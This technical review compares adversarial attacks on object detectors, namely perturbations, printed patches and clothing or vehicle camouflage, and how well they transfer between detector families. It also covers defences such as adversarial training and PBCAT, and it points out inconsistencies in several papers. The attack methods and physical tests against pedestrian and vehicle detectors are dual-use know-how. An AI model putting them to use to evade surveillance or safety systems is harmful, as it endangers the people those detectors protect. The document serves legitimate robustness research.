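The paper's equations add the gradients, as above, but its algorithm subtracts them. The correct sign depends on f, which the paper does not define clearly. If f is a confidence, L rises as the attack succeeds, so the gradients should be added. If f is the detector's training loss, L falls as the attack succeeds, so they should be subtracted.

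Let g be the gradient of L at a pixel of the attacked image, and take the version with plus signs. As long as clipping has no effect, the gradient for the weight is g × P. With g = 3 and P = 0.02, it is 0.06, and the weight rises because the perturbation already points in a useful direction. With P = −0.02, the weight falls. A pixel with P = 0.02 and a weight of 1.5 changes by 0.03. A weight of 2 would make this 0.04, but clipping reduces it to the common limit of 0.031. The weights cannot move any pixel past this limit. They only affect how quickly pixels reach it and how little the others change.

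AFOG's finished perturbations are fairly spread out. On DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone, AFOG changes 97% of the pixels, by an average of 0.0173, compared with 0.0155 for uniform random noise within the same limits. In example maps, the weights are high on objects, but also in places such as the sky above a boat.

### White-box results on twelve transformers

The main experiments run AFOG for ten iterations on each detector and test it on the same detector, using 5,000 COCO images. AFOG also has a vanishing variant, which treats "no objects" as the correct answer, and a fabrication variant, which tries to create false detections. DINO, in the table, is a successor of DETR that uses deformable attention, in which each query draws on only a few sampled positions of the image instead of all of them.

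| Detector | Clean mAP | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR, ResNet-50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR, ResNet-101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
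| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

The reduction of "up to 37.79×" in the paper's introduction comes from the fabrication variant on AlignDETR. Plain AFOG reduces mAP by a factor of 2.5 to 14.

Learned weights improve AFOG's result by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%, on InternImage. These percentages are relative to an mAP that is already low. AFOG reduces InternImage's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3, so the same attack without learned weights must leave it at roughly 10, a difference of only two or three points. The choice of attack goal matters more. Averaged over the twelve detectors, mAP is 8.7 under plain AFOG and 2.7 under the vanishing variant.

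AFOG also works on convolutional detectors, again with access to their weights. On PASCAL VOC, it lowers SSD from 76.11 to 0.50 and Faster R-CNN from 67.37 to 2.38, slightly below TOG's 0.86 and 2.64. TOG is stronger on YOLOv3, which it lowers to 0.56, compared with 2.28 for AFOG.

### How well AFOG transfers

The main paper tests AFOG only on the detector used to compute it, so the claim that AFOG outperforms earlier attacks by up to 83% is not evidence of transfer. That figure comes from comparing AFOG's score of 7.3 on Swin-L with 42.3 for GHFD, an attack computed on a different detector. Although GHFD had twice the perturbation limit, AFOG had the weights of the detector it was attacking. The same table includes RAD, with scores of 27.2 on DETR and 47.2 on Swin.

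Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) provide such a test in *Corrupting Attention*, which compares AFOG with their own attack on the attention weights inside a transformer's encoder. For positions inside detected objects, their attack tries to replace the values that determine these weights. The simplest version makes all the values equal, so that each position draws equally on the whole image. The attack's loss contains no detection score. Both detectors in the table, DETR and DINO, have a ResNet-50 backbone.

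| Computed on | Tested on | Clean mAP | AFOG | Attack on encoder attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | DETR | 42.1 | 4.1 | 0.97 |
| DINO | DINO | 49.2 | 5.3 | 4.18 |
| DETR | DINO | 49.2 | 17.81 | 12.19 |
| DINO | DETR | 42.1 | 13.20 | 12.35 |

AFOG removes about 90% of a detector's mAP when computed with that detector's weights, and 64 to 69% when transferred between DETR and DINO. This transfer is an easy case because the two detectors belong to the same family and have the same type of backbone. An OSFD attack computed on Faster R-CNN left DETR with an mAP of 0.4. It used a smaller perturbation limit than AFOG, but 200 steps instead of 10 and different photographs. Pandey and colleagues report scores of 2.8 on DETR and 5.4 on DINO for attacks computed on convolutional detectors. These results suggest that a transformer surrogate is not essential, though only a test with equal perturbation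 limits and step counts could rank the methods.

Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the attention itself is the weakness, because four ways of corrupting it each reduce DETR to below 3 mAP, while random noise leaves it at 39.9. But all four attacks must change the image, which also changes the backbone features from which the encoder computes its attention. DINO even computes its attention weights directly from the features at a single position. An attack could therefore succeed by corrupting the features and disturb the attention only as a side effect. Attacking DETR's backbone with OSFD's loss, using the same perturbation limit and number of steps, would help separate the two explanations.

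### Comparison with redistribution over the whole map

The separable-attention attack also changes internal features, but it evaluates them by their combined effect on a heat map. The other attacks don't use that map, and they differ in what they reweight and how much information about the objects they require.

| Attack | What it reweights | Object information | Transfer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
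| Separable attention | Grad-CAM map over the whole image | Vehicle mask, used in the loss | One-stage, two-stage, Deformable DETR |
| OSFD | Activations in all backbone stages | Object boxes, used for the transformations | One-stage, two-stage, anchor-free, DETR |
| MFA | Activations in three detection layers | True boxes for the loss, vehicle mask for rendering | One-stage, two-stage, anchor-free, Swin backbone |
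| AFOG | Pixels of the perturbation | The surrogate's clean detections | DETR and DINO, both with ResNet-50 |

Only the separable-attention loss needs a mask to tell the object from the background. OSFD and AFOG therefore work on ordinary photographs, which rarely come with precise outlines. MFA's loss could too, since its mask is only used to paste the vehicle into the scene. These three losses also don't depend on residual blocks, so they avoid the difficulty encountered in T-SEA with applying ShakeDrop to transformers. Ding and colleagues used a detector with a Swin backbone as a surrogate without changing their method.

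The losses also differ in how they treat the background. Separable attention rewards a stronger response anywhere in the background. OSFD aims for one only near the object's border, where a false box can interfere with the true one. MFA has no term for the background, and AFOG leaves the effect on features entirely to the detection loss. No published test compares these losses on the same images with the same kind of perturbation, so it is still unclear whether a response near the border disrupts other detectors more than one far away. MFA and separable attention would be the easiest pair to compare, since both optimise vehicle camouflage and have used YOLOv3 as the surrogate. Their published success rates are not directly comparable, because the two papers report very different scores for the same baselines.

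## How well attacks transfer between detector families

Transfer results are usually reported for a pair of detectors, such as YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. These differ in several ways at once, so knowing which pair was tested doesn't explain why an attack failed to transfer. Chow and colleagues therefore distinguish three kinds of transfer. Cross-algorithm transfer is between detection methods, for example from SSD to YOLOv3. Cross-backbone transfer is between detectors that use different networks to extract features. In cross-resolution transfer, the attack has to work after being resized to another input size.

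### Algorithm, backbone and input resolution

Chow and colleagues tested all three with their TOG attack on detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. The last column of this table is calculated from their scores.

| What differs | Surrogate and target | Clean mAP | mAP under attack | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | YOLOv3 at 416 pixels to the same network at 480 | 83.65 | 12.16 | 85% |
| Resolution | YOLOv3 at 416 pixels to the same network at 352 | 82.71 | 25.26 | 69% |
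| Backbone | YOLOv3 with Darknet to YOLOv3 with MobileNet | 71.84 | 60.13 | 16% |
| Backbone | The reverse | 83.43 | 74.62 | 11% |
| Resolution and weights | SSD300 to SSD512 | 79.83 | 38.79 | 51% |
| Resolution and weights | The reverse | 76.11 | 58.00 | 24% |
| Algorithm and resolution | SSD512 to Faster R-CNN | 67.37 | 35.98 | 47% |
| Algorithm and resolution | The reverse | 79.83 | 78.09 | 2% |

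The attack kept most of its effect when the input size changed but lost most of it when the backbone changed, even though both detectors were YOLOv3. The attack computed on SSD512 worked far better on Faster R-CNN, which uses a different algorithm but the same VGG16 backbone. The shared backbone did not help when the attack was computed on Faster R-CNN and tested on SSD512.

Input size explains part of this asymmetry. The three VGG16 detectors take images of 300, 512 and 600 pixels, and in all three pairs the attack transferred better from the detector with the smaller input to the one with the larger input than in reverse. This fits Chow and colleagues' finding that shrinking an image destroys fine detail in the perturbation. But shrinking can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbation computed on Faster R-CNN at 600 pixels still lowered that network's mAP from 68.00 to 15.07 at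 500 pixels, but hardly affected SSD512.

In Chow and colleagues' tests, UEA transferred at least as well to detectors with a different backbone as to those with the same one, although they also expect attacks on backbone features, such as UEA, to work on any detector that shares the backbone. When computed on Faster R-CNN, UEA lowered mAP by 38% on SSD300 and 40% on SSD512, which share Faster R-CNN's backbone, and by 38% and 56% on the two YOLOv3 models, which do not. UEA's very large pixel changes more likely explain its good transfer. A shared backbone clearly did help OSFD, the later feature attack, so the benefit of sharing one seems to depend on the attack.

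### The best surrogates for patches

Faster R-CNN was the worst surrogate in these tests, with an average fall of only 3% on the other four detectors. It was a much better surrogate for patch attacks. Huang and colleagues trained T-SEA and AdvPatch patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on the other seven. The means for YOLO targets are calculated from the published scores.

| Surrogate | T-SEA on the surrogate | T-SEA, other YOLO versions | T-SEA, Faster R-CNN | T-SEA, SSD | T-SEA, all seven | AdvPatch, all seven |
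|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 1.73 | 5.4 | 16.38 | 20.55 | 9.16 | 36.46 |
| YOLOv3 | 5.76 | 38.4 | 37.62 | 52.26 | 40.28 | 57.19 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.51 | 46.2 | 49.12 | 55.44 | 47.93 | 61.83 |
| YOLOv4 | 4.22 | 10.7 | 16.24 | 29.43 | 14.18 | 36.17 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 4.11 | 40.2 | 46.06 | 49.39 | 42.35 | 55.90 |
| YOLOv5 | 1.37 | 17.8 | 17.14 | 30.78 | 19.59 | 48.25 |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.08 | 8.3 | – | 26.46 | 10.91 | 26.75 |
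| SSD | 5.13 | 17.7 | 28.54 | – | 19.29 | 51.61 |

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack method. Plain AdvPatch trained on Faster R-CNN (26.75) beats full T-SEA trained on YOLOv3 (40.28) or on either of the tiny models. Switching from AdvPatch to T-SEA gains 14 to 32 points, depending on the surrogate, while T-SEA's own results differ by 39 points between the best and worst surrogates.

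Each row's mean leaves out that row's own surrogate, so the means cover slightly different targets. This hardly affects the comparison between the top rows, YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN, which average 8.0 and 11.2 on the six targets they share.

Detector family is a poor predictor of transfer here. Patches trained on YOLO detectors reduce other YOLO versions to an average mAP of 26.5, while the Faster R-CNN patch reduces them to 8.3. Of the six YOLO surrogates, only YOLOv2 does better against other YOLO versions. The YOLOv3 patch reduces YOLOv5 to 58.02, compared with 10.45 for the Faster R-CNN patch.

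Success on the surrogate doesn't predict success on other detectors either. YOLOv3-tiny has the lowest score when attacked with the patch trained on it, but that patch transfers worst. A small network may be easy to defeat with patterns that don't affect larger networks. That would also explain the result for YOLOv4-tiny, but not why full-size YOLOv3 is almost as bad a surrogate. YOLOv3 was a good surrogate for RAD, so the cause may be how the patch attack works on it or the particular weights used.

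Targets also differ in how well they withstand transferred patches. Averaged over the seven patches trained on other detectors, SSD has an mAP of 37.8 and YOLOv3-tiny has 12.5. This gap is smaller than the one between surrogates, so in this experiment the choice of surrogate matters more than the choice of target. However, the experiment used only one patch per surrogate, and its eight detectors include neither RetinaNet nor a transformer.

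### RetinaNet in the camouflage study

Zhang and colleagues included both in their tests of the separable-attention camouflage. The table shows ASR in percent, so here a higher number means a stronger attack. Brackets mark targets with the same design as the surrogate.

| Surrogate | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | YOLOv5 | SSD | RetinaNet | Deformable DETR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 83.3 | 68.3 | 31.0 | 80.5 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
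| YOLOv5 | 77.3 | 72.0 | (78.2) | 86.4 | 53.3 | 83.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | (92.7) | 77.0 | 12.3 | 81.9 | 77.0 | 56.2 |
| RetinaNet | 89.8 | 75.2 | 15.3 | 72.7 | (85.8) | 52.2 |

RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are similar by this measure. The pattern trained on RetinaNet works slightly better on Faster R-CNN (89.8%) than on the second copy of RetinaNet (85.8%). In their usual library versions, both detectors have a ResNet backbone with a feature pyramid, which would explain the similarity better than their heads or training losses.

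The YOLOv5 pattern fools Faster R-CNN in 77.3% of cases, but the Faster R-CNN pattern fools YOLOv5 in only 12.3%. YOLOv5 resists all the patterns trained on other detectors, including the one from YOLOv3, so this asymmetry is probably due more to YOLOv5's general resistance to transferred patterns than to its pairing with Faster R-CNN.

How well attacks transfer between two detectors also isn't fixed by their architectures. T-SEA transfers better from Faster R-CNN to YOLOv5 than from YOLOv5 to Faster R-CNN, leaving the target detector with 10.45 and 17.14 mAP respectively (lower means a stronger attack). The difference grows after accounting for the damage done by a plain white patch. The YOLOv5 weights, the objects and the attacks all differ between the two papers.

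The new loss doesn't win everywhere. FCA, which lowers detection scores without using attention, beats it in five of the 24 cells. From Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet, FCA reaches 84.7% and DAS 80.5%, compared with 77.0% for separable attention. The average lead over FCA also depends heavily on the surrogate:

| Surrogate | FCA, mean ASR | Separable attention, mean ASR | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 45.6 | 67.3 | 21.7 |
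| YOLOv5 | 66.4 | 75.1 | 8.7 |
| Faster R-CNN | 62.9 | 66.2 | 3.3 |
| RetinaNet | 63.4 | 65.2 | 1.8 |

These means are calculated from the published scores and include the cells in brackets. The lead of almost 22 points appears only with YOLOv3, the surrogate Zhang and colleagues used to compare settings for their loss. With RetinaNet as the surrogate, the two losses perform nearly equally.

Which target suffers more here also depends on whether the damage is measured by AP or ASR. The YOLOv5 pattern reaches a higher ASR on Deformable DETR (83.3%) than on Mask R-CNN (72.0%), but Deformable DETR keeps an AP of 59.7 and Mask R-CNN only 32.9. Deformable DETR probably still scores many vehicles above its false alarms but below the ASR threshold. Lowering the threshold could therefore recover more detections from Deformable DETR than from Mask R-CNN.

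### Two pedestrian attacks from 2026

In *AdvSerial*, Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026) designed a clothing texture to hide pedestrians from cameras mounted high above the street. They optimise the texture on flat photographs and on a rendered 3D person, where it covers the clothes, or about 85% of the body. The loss lowers the detector's confidence and also penalises detections that interrupt a run of missed frames, because a tracker can recover from a single missed frame.

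The researchers describe transfer within the YOLO family as strongest, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 87.05% from YOLOv5 to YOLOv2. ASR ranges from 3.81% to 29.90% from YOLO to Faster R-CNN, and from 16.19% to 61.90% from YOLO to Deformable DETR. Transfer from Deformable DETR to YOLO is higher, at 74.10% to 74.67%. The researchers attribute these differences to features specific to each family and to mismatched heads and training objectives, but they do not test these causes separately.

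*AdvSerial* gives conflicting figures for Faster R-CNN. In its comparison with earlier attacks, the texture trained on YOLOv2 reaches an attack success rate of 79.24% on Faster R-CNN, far above the range of 3.81% to 29.90% reported elsewhere in the paper. The overlap threshold can't explain the difference, because the rate in that comparison is already 76.62% at an IoU of 0.1. The number of test images probably doesn't explain it either. Nearly all the rates in both places correspond to a whole number of images out of 525 (79.24% is 416 and 29.90% is 157), although the digital test set supposedly has 3,696 images. Until someone resolves the conflict, *AdvSerial* is weak evidence that attacks fail to transfer from YOLO to Faster R-CNN.

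Transfer within the YOLO family is also uneven. The texture trained on YOLOv2 lowers recall to 63.81% on YOLOv8n and 67.05% on YOLOv10n, but only to 92.38% on YOLOv12n, whose backbone uses a form of attention. Seven earlier patches leave YOLOv12n with a recall between 92.57% and 98.29%, so the new texture is only slightly more effective than the best of them.

The physical tests used printed clothes and a surveillance camera, at distances of 5 to 30 metres outdoors. In one test, YOLOv5 missed the person in 392 of 525 images. Because the texture had been trained on YOLOv5, this result shows that the attack survives printing and filming but doesn't show that it transfers. In ten videos, a texture trained on the small version of YOLOv5 cut the detection rate to 8.73% for people standing still and 35.63% for people walking. Walking folds the cloth, which partly hides the pattern.

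*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu et al., 2026) reports successful transfer in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. Its attack, TriPatch, adds two terms to the usual confidence loss. One reduces the overlap between predicted boxes and the pedestrian, and the other is meant to make NMS delete more candidate boxes. As printed, minimising the second term pushes the boxes apart, so NMS would delete fewer of them. The term could still help the attack because minimising it also lowers the boxes' scores.

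TriPatch's transfer table has a problem of its own. Its header identifies the columns as the detectors used for training, but the text identifies them as the targets. On INRIA, the text's version is more plausible. The header's version would mean that a patch trained on YOLOv2 left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 1.15, while a patch trained on Faster R-CNN itself left it with 28.40. With the columns as targets, the mean scores calculated from the table are as follows:

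| Photographs | YOLO to Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN to YOLO |
|---|---|---|
| INRIA | 35.5 | 14.4 |
| COCO | 19.9 | 13.1 |

If the columns are the surrogates, the two directions swap. Transfer is substantial either way, and on the more likely reading it is stronger from Faster R-CNN to YOLO, as in T-SEA. Yan and colleagues write that the attacks generally worked better on INRIA than on COCO, but most of their scores show the opposite.

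The comparison with T-SEA doesn't measure transfer, because TriPatch was scored on its own surrogates. T-SEA's results are also much weaker in this comparison than in its own paper, for example 31.16 instead of 3.08 on Faster R-CNN. Against the figures in the T-SEA paper, TriPatch would do better on only one of the six shared detectors, YOLOv2. Some baseline scores match the T-SEA paper to two decimals and others don't, so the table may mix copied figures with new measurements.

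Yan and colleagues also printed a 24-centimetre patch and tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and at three angles, with 20 trials for each combination. With so few trials, an observed success rate of 80% is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. They don't name the surrogate or the target for this test, so it can't count as evidence of transfer between detectors.

### Why the studies disagree

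The table below summarises all four attacks by family. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the test images differ and a stronger attack gives a lower mAP but a higher ASR. Single mAP figures are means over the available pairs. TriPatch's scores come from INRIA, and its columns are read as targets.

| From surrogate to target | T-SEA, mAP | TriPatch, mAP | Separable attention, ASR | AdvSerial, ASR |
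|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO to another YOLO | 26.5 | 13.6 | 31.0 | 87.1 (one pair) |
| YOLO to Faster R-CNN | 30.4 | 35.5 | 77.3–83.3 | 3.8–29.9, or 79.2 |
| Faster R-CNN to YOLO | 8.3 | 14.4 | 12.3 | – |
| YOLO to SSD | 39.6 | – | 80.5–86.4 | – |
| SSD to YOLO | 17.7 | – | – | – |
| YOLO to RetinaNet | – | – | 53.3–72.2 | – |
| RetinaNet to YOLO | – | – | 15.3 | – |
| YOLO to Deformable DETR | – | – | 68.5–83.3 | 16.2–61.9 |
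| Deformable DETR to YOLO | – | – | – | 74.1–74.7 |

Different metrics probably explain much of the disagreement about Faster R-CNN. A plain white patch lowers its mAP by about 40 points in T-SEA, but plain white clothing makes it miss only 5.52% of pedestrians in *AdvSerial*. T-SEA treats the detector's predictions on clean images as ground truth, including weak ones that may disappear when anything covers part of the person. *AdvSerial* counts a failure only when no correct box with a confidence above 0.5 remains.

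The official T-SEA patch, which Yuanhao Huang and colleagues included among their baselines, is a more direct example. In the T-SEA paper, the version trained on YOLOv2 reduces Faster R-CNN's mAP to 16.38, which suggests that the detector barely works. On the clothes in *AdvSerial*, the patch reaches an ASR of 22.86%, so Faster R-CNN still finds more than three quarters of the people. The difference isn't due to the metric alone, because the new viewpoint and the clothing must also have weakened the patch.

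The same test again casts doubt on T-SEA's advantage over AdvPatch outside T-SEA's original setting. AdvPatch does better on both YOLOv2 (52.57% against 46.29%) and Faster R-CNN (25.71% against 22.86%). Yuanhao Huang and colleagues were promoting their own attack, but they had no obvious reason to favor either of these baselines. Neither patch was trained for this task, in which patches designed for flat photographs were placed on clothing seen from above.

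Patch area alone does not explain how well these attacks transfer. The AdvSerial texture covers most of the body and should transfer better than a small square, but the lower of its two reported results for Faster R-CNN is the weakest in the table. Clothing bends and shades itself, and a steep camera angle hides part of it, so the visible area differs from the covered area. The vehicle in the camouflage study, by contrast, is rigid, and only the viewpoint changes between training and testing.

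Training data may matter even more. Zhang and colleagues' detectors all shared the same training data, so they may recognise the vehicle by the same few surface features. If so, a single pattern can hide those features from all of them. Yuanhao Huang and colleagues used detectors trained on COCO, which contains many kinds of people and scenes. No experiment varies training data, area and metric separately, so their separate contributions are unknown.

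### What a transfer score can hide

When a study treats a detector's predictions on clean images as correct, its score omits the mistakes the detector made on those images. Suppose ten people appear in the test images. Detector A finds all ten, while detector B finds six and also reports two lampposts as people. The attack then makes each detector miss three of the people it had found.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
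|---|---|---|
| Real people found before the attack | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Clean predictions counted as correct | 10 | 8 |
| Clean predictions that remain | 7 (70%) | 5 (62.5%) |
| Real people found under attack | 7 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

B finds fewer than half as many people as A, but if the attack creates no false alarms, the AP will be close to the percentages in the third row, which makes the two detectors look similar. The score would have been the same if the attack had removed B's lampposts instead of two people. Such scores measure how much an attack changes a detector's output, so they are useful for comparing attacks on one detector but not for deciding which detector is safer.

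ASR can mislead in the opposite way if it includes objects that the detector would have missed anyway. Yuanhao Huang and colleagues also tested Sparse4D-v3, a 3D detector that combines images from several cameras over time. Its "ASR" is 36.01% without any attack and 36.21% with the T-SEA patch, so the patch has almost no effect. Their own texture reaches 65.84%, only slightly more than the 64.61% for AdvTshirt, a patch from 2020. Chow and colleagues' definition of ASR for vanishing attacks avoids this problem by excluding objects that the detector misses without an attack.

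The bracketed cells in the camouflage study aren't real transfer results. The YOLOv5 target is the surrogate itself, and the Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet targets are versions of the surrogates taken from another software library and trained on the same data. These cells are still useful as a reference. Switching to new weights for the same design weakens the attack only slightly, so the much lower rates on YOLOv5 must have another cause.

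T-SEA's only physical evidence is a demonstration in which a person holds up a tablet showing the patch. YOLOv5 and SSD fail to detect the person but still detect other objects. Hao Huang and colleagues present it as a simple case rather than a main result. They don't say which detector the patch was trained on, how often the demonstration worked or how the detectors responded to a blank screen. A backlit tablet also avoids the colour changes and folds that weaken printed patches.

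An ordinary ASR doesn't fully measure the success of some attacks. In *SwitchPatch*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed a patch for objects such as stop signs that stays harmless until a visual trigger appears, for example coloured light on the patch or a traffic cone beside the sign. The patch transfers only if the target detector works without the trigger and fails with it. If the patch hid the sign in 80% of scenes when the trigger was present and in 50% when it was absent, the ASR would be 80%, but the switch would work in at most 50% of scenes.

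Jiang and colleagues' theory gives a reason to expect transfer between detector families to be harder. For one type of trigger, they derive sufficient conditions for a suitable patch to exist, including that the gradients with and without the trigger don't point in similar directions and that the gradient with the trigger is large enough. Both conditions depend on the model, so a surrogate may meet them when the target does not. They tested their method on three object detectors, in both white-box and black-box settings.

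### Does the focal loss affect transfer?

None of these studies separates the effect of the focal loss from the effects of the backbone and the feature pyramid. T-SEA, TriPatch and *AdvSerial* do not test RetinaNet, and the camouflage study includes no RetinaNet trained without the focal loss.

That study still offers some indirect evidence that training with the focal loss does not greatly change a surrogate's weaknesses. RetinaNet uses the focal loss and the standard Faster R-CNN does not, yet patterns trained on the two give results within 4 points of each other on Mask R-CNN, YOLOv5 and Deformable DETR.

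RetinaNet looks somewhat harder to attack than Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues tested four losses with two YOLO surrogates, and RetinaNet had a lower ASR and a higher AP than Faster R-CNN in all eight combinations. With separable attention trained on YOLOv5, for example, the ASR was 53.3% on RetinaNet and 77.3% on Faster R-CNN. But RAD lowered the mAP of the two detectors by almost the same proportion, so the difference doesn't hold for every attack. The difference could come from RetinaNet's single-stage design or from the particular weights used.

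Like RetinaNet, the standard version of Deformable DETR trains its class scores with the focal loss, but the same attacks transfer differently to the two detectors. The YOLOv5 pattern reaches an ASR of 83.3% on Deformable DETR, 30 points more than on RetinaNet, while the Faster R-CNN pattern's ASR is about 21 points higher on RetinaNet. Whether a detector uses the focal loss therefore doesn't predict which attacks will transfer to it.

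A fairly simple direct test would be to train several pairs of RetinaNets that differ only in the focal loss setting, g = 0 or g = 2, and attack them all with the same patches from the same surrogates. Several pairs are necessary because even detectors trained with identical settings can differ in vulnerability. The two versions will also differ in accuracy on clean images, so the ASR should count only objects that both detect without the patch.

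## Testing and defending detectors against transferred attacks

Keeping a detector's weights secret is weak protection. It stops attackers from computing an attack on the detector directly, but attacks built on public detectors often transfer to it. Testing a detector only against attacks built on a single surrogate also can't show that it is safe, because the choice of surrogate can change the result more than the choice of attack.

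Test results for defences depend heavily on what the attacker knows. An adaptive attack is computed with full knowledge of the defence. Adaptive tests matter even when the detector's weights are secret, because an attacker who guesses which public defence a system uses can add the same defence to the surrogate model.

### Choosing surrogates for a test

Cox and Bunzel (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* that no test can cover every transferred attack. A tester would have to find every perturbation that fools both the target and some possible surrogate, and there are far too many to search. They propose choosing a few surrogates by their similarity to the target, including some very similar and some very different ones. The different ones should reveal weaknesses that the similar ones don't.

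They measure similarity with centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same images through two networks, records how similar each network's activations are for every pair of images, and compares the two sets of similarities to get a score between 0 and 1. When each network has only one activation, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two networks' activations. If three images give activations of −1, 0 and 1 in the target, a surrogate with −2, 0 and 2 scores 1, one with −1, −1 and 2 scores 0.75, and one with 1, −2 and 1 scores 0.

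Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, and preferably at least five. At least one should have a CKA of about 0.55 or more with the target, and at least one 0.35 or less. Most convolutional architectures score between 0.32 and 0.57 with each other, so many candidates will fall between the two thresholds and the tester may have to measure quite a few. Cox and Bunzel report no experiments on the proposal, and its thresholds come from work on convolutional networks in general rather than from tests on detectors. Still, its basic idea fits the patch results, where a Faster R-CNN patch damaged YOLO detectors more than most YOLO patches did.

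Varying the backbone of the surrogate detectors is probably more important than varying the head. Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that attacks transferred more easily between detectors with the same backbone and different heads than between detectors with different backbones. Five surrogates that all use a ResNet-50 therefore make a narrower test than five with different backbones.

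Surrogates hardened by defensive training are also worth including. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) computed patches on hardened versions of YOLOv10 and tested them on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. In some settings, patches from a detector hardened once were clearly stronger than patches from the original detector.

Developers have their own detector's weights, so they should test it with direct attacks as well as transferred ones. Fixed image sets such as AOCO are useful for a quick first check, but they cannot replace either test.

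### Adversarial training and the backbone

Adversarial training exposes a detector to attacks while it learns. It looks for the weights that minimise

average over images of [ max over allowed δ of loss(f(x + δ), y) ]

The inner maximisation, the attacker's search for a perturbation δ, is slow because it normally takes many gradient calculations for each update of the weights. Li, Chen and Hu reduce the computation by processing each batch four times in a row and using each backward pass to update both the detector's weights and the perturbation. They also make a quarter as many passes through the dataset, which keeps the training time close to normal. Training with a full ten-step attack gave almost the same accuracy but took roughly ten times as long.

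Their main finding concerns the backbone. Developers usually start with a backbone trained to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs, and earlier work on adversarial training did the same. Li, Chen and Hu instead started with backbones adversarially trained on ImageNet. The table shows AP at an IoU of 0.5 for Faster R-CNN on COCO. The attacks were adaptive and could change each pixel by up to 4 of 255 levels.

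| Training | Clean images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 18.6 |
| Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | 49.3 | 25.5 |
| Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T | 55.4 | 32.4 |

The robust backbone improves both scores, but with ResNet-50 the detector still loses 13 points on clean images. The detection head makes less difference than the backbone. Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector FCOS and the transformer detector DN-DETR all score between 25.2 and 27.7 under attack when they use the same robust ResNet-50. Switching to the newer ConvNeXt-T backbone raises these scores by 4 to 7 points.

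Fine-tuning can undo the benefit of adversarial pre-training. On PASCAL VOC, Li, Chen and Hu trained the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate, and the detector scored 69.7 on clean images and 32.2 under attack. At the full rate, the scores fell to 54.2 and 21.2, presumably because training overwrote much of what the backbone had learned. Adversarial pre-training takes three or four times as long as ordinary pre-training, but robust versions of common backbones are publicly available. The resulting detector runs no slower than an ordinary one with the same architecture.

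These results cover only small changes to all pixels. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to patches and clothing. During training, it places a square patch at a random position in about half of the object boxes. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the patch is 40 pixels wide. PBCAT divides the patch into 64 smaller squares and keeps the 32 with the largest gradients, which cover 8% of the box. It then adds a faint perturbation to the whole image. The next table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for detecting people at an IoU of 0.5, again under adaptive attacks. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are patterns that cover a person's clothes, tested on a rendered 3D person.

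| Training | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | Clean renderings | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Adversarial, small perturbations only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Training on small perturbations alone helps against patches and textures, even though it was not designed to stop them. In the ablation, a detector trained only on square patches scored 35.4 under AdvPatch, slightly less than with no defence. Adding small perturbations to the training raised the score to 72.8. PBCAT lost less than one point on clean photographs, but it would probably lose more on harder datasets, since pedestrians in INRIA are fairly easy to detect and the related method above lost far more on COCO. Training with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 for small perturbations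 only.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also tested T-SEA patches computed on an ordinary Faster R-CNN, without knowledge of the defence. These patches reduced the ordinary detector's score to 31.7, but the PBCAT version still scored 90.9. It scored only 77.6 under the adaptive AdvPatch attack, even though AdvPatch was weaker than T-SEA against the ordinary detector. Testing the defence only with patches transferred from an ordinary detector would therefore have overstated its robustness.

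The same problem appears when the surrogates are hardened too. The PBCAT version of FCOS scored about 80 against AdvPatch patches computed on the PBCAT versions of Faster R-CNN and DN-DETR, but 58.0 against a patch computed on FCOS itself. The labels in the published table are ambiguous, but this reading agrees with the text. FCOS would seem about as robust as Faster R-CNN, which scored 77.6 when attacked directly, if judged by transfer alone.

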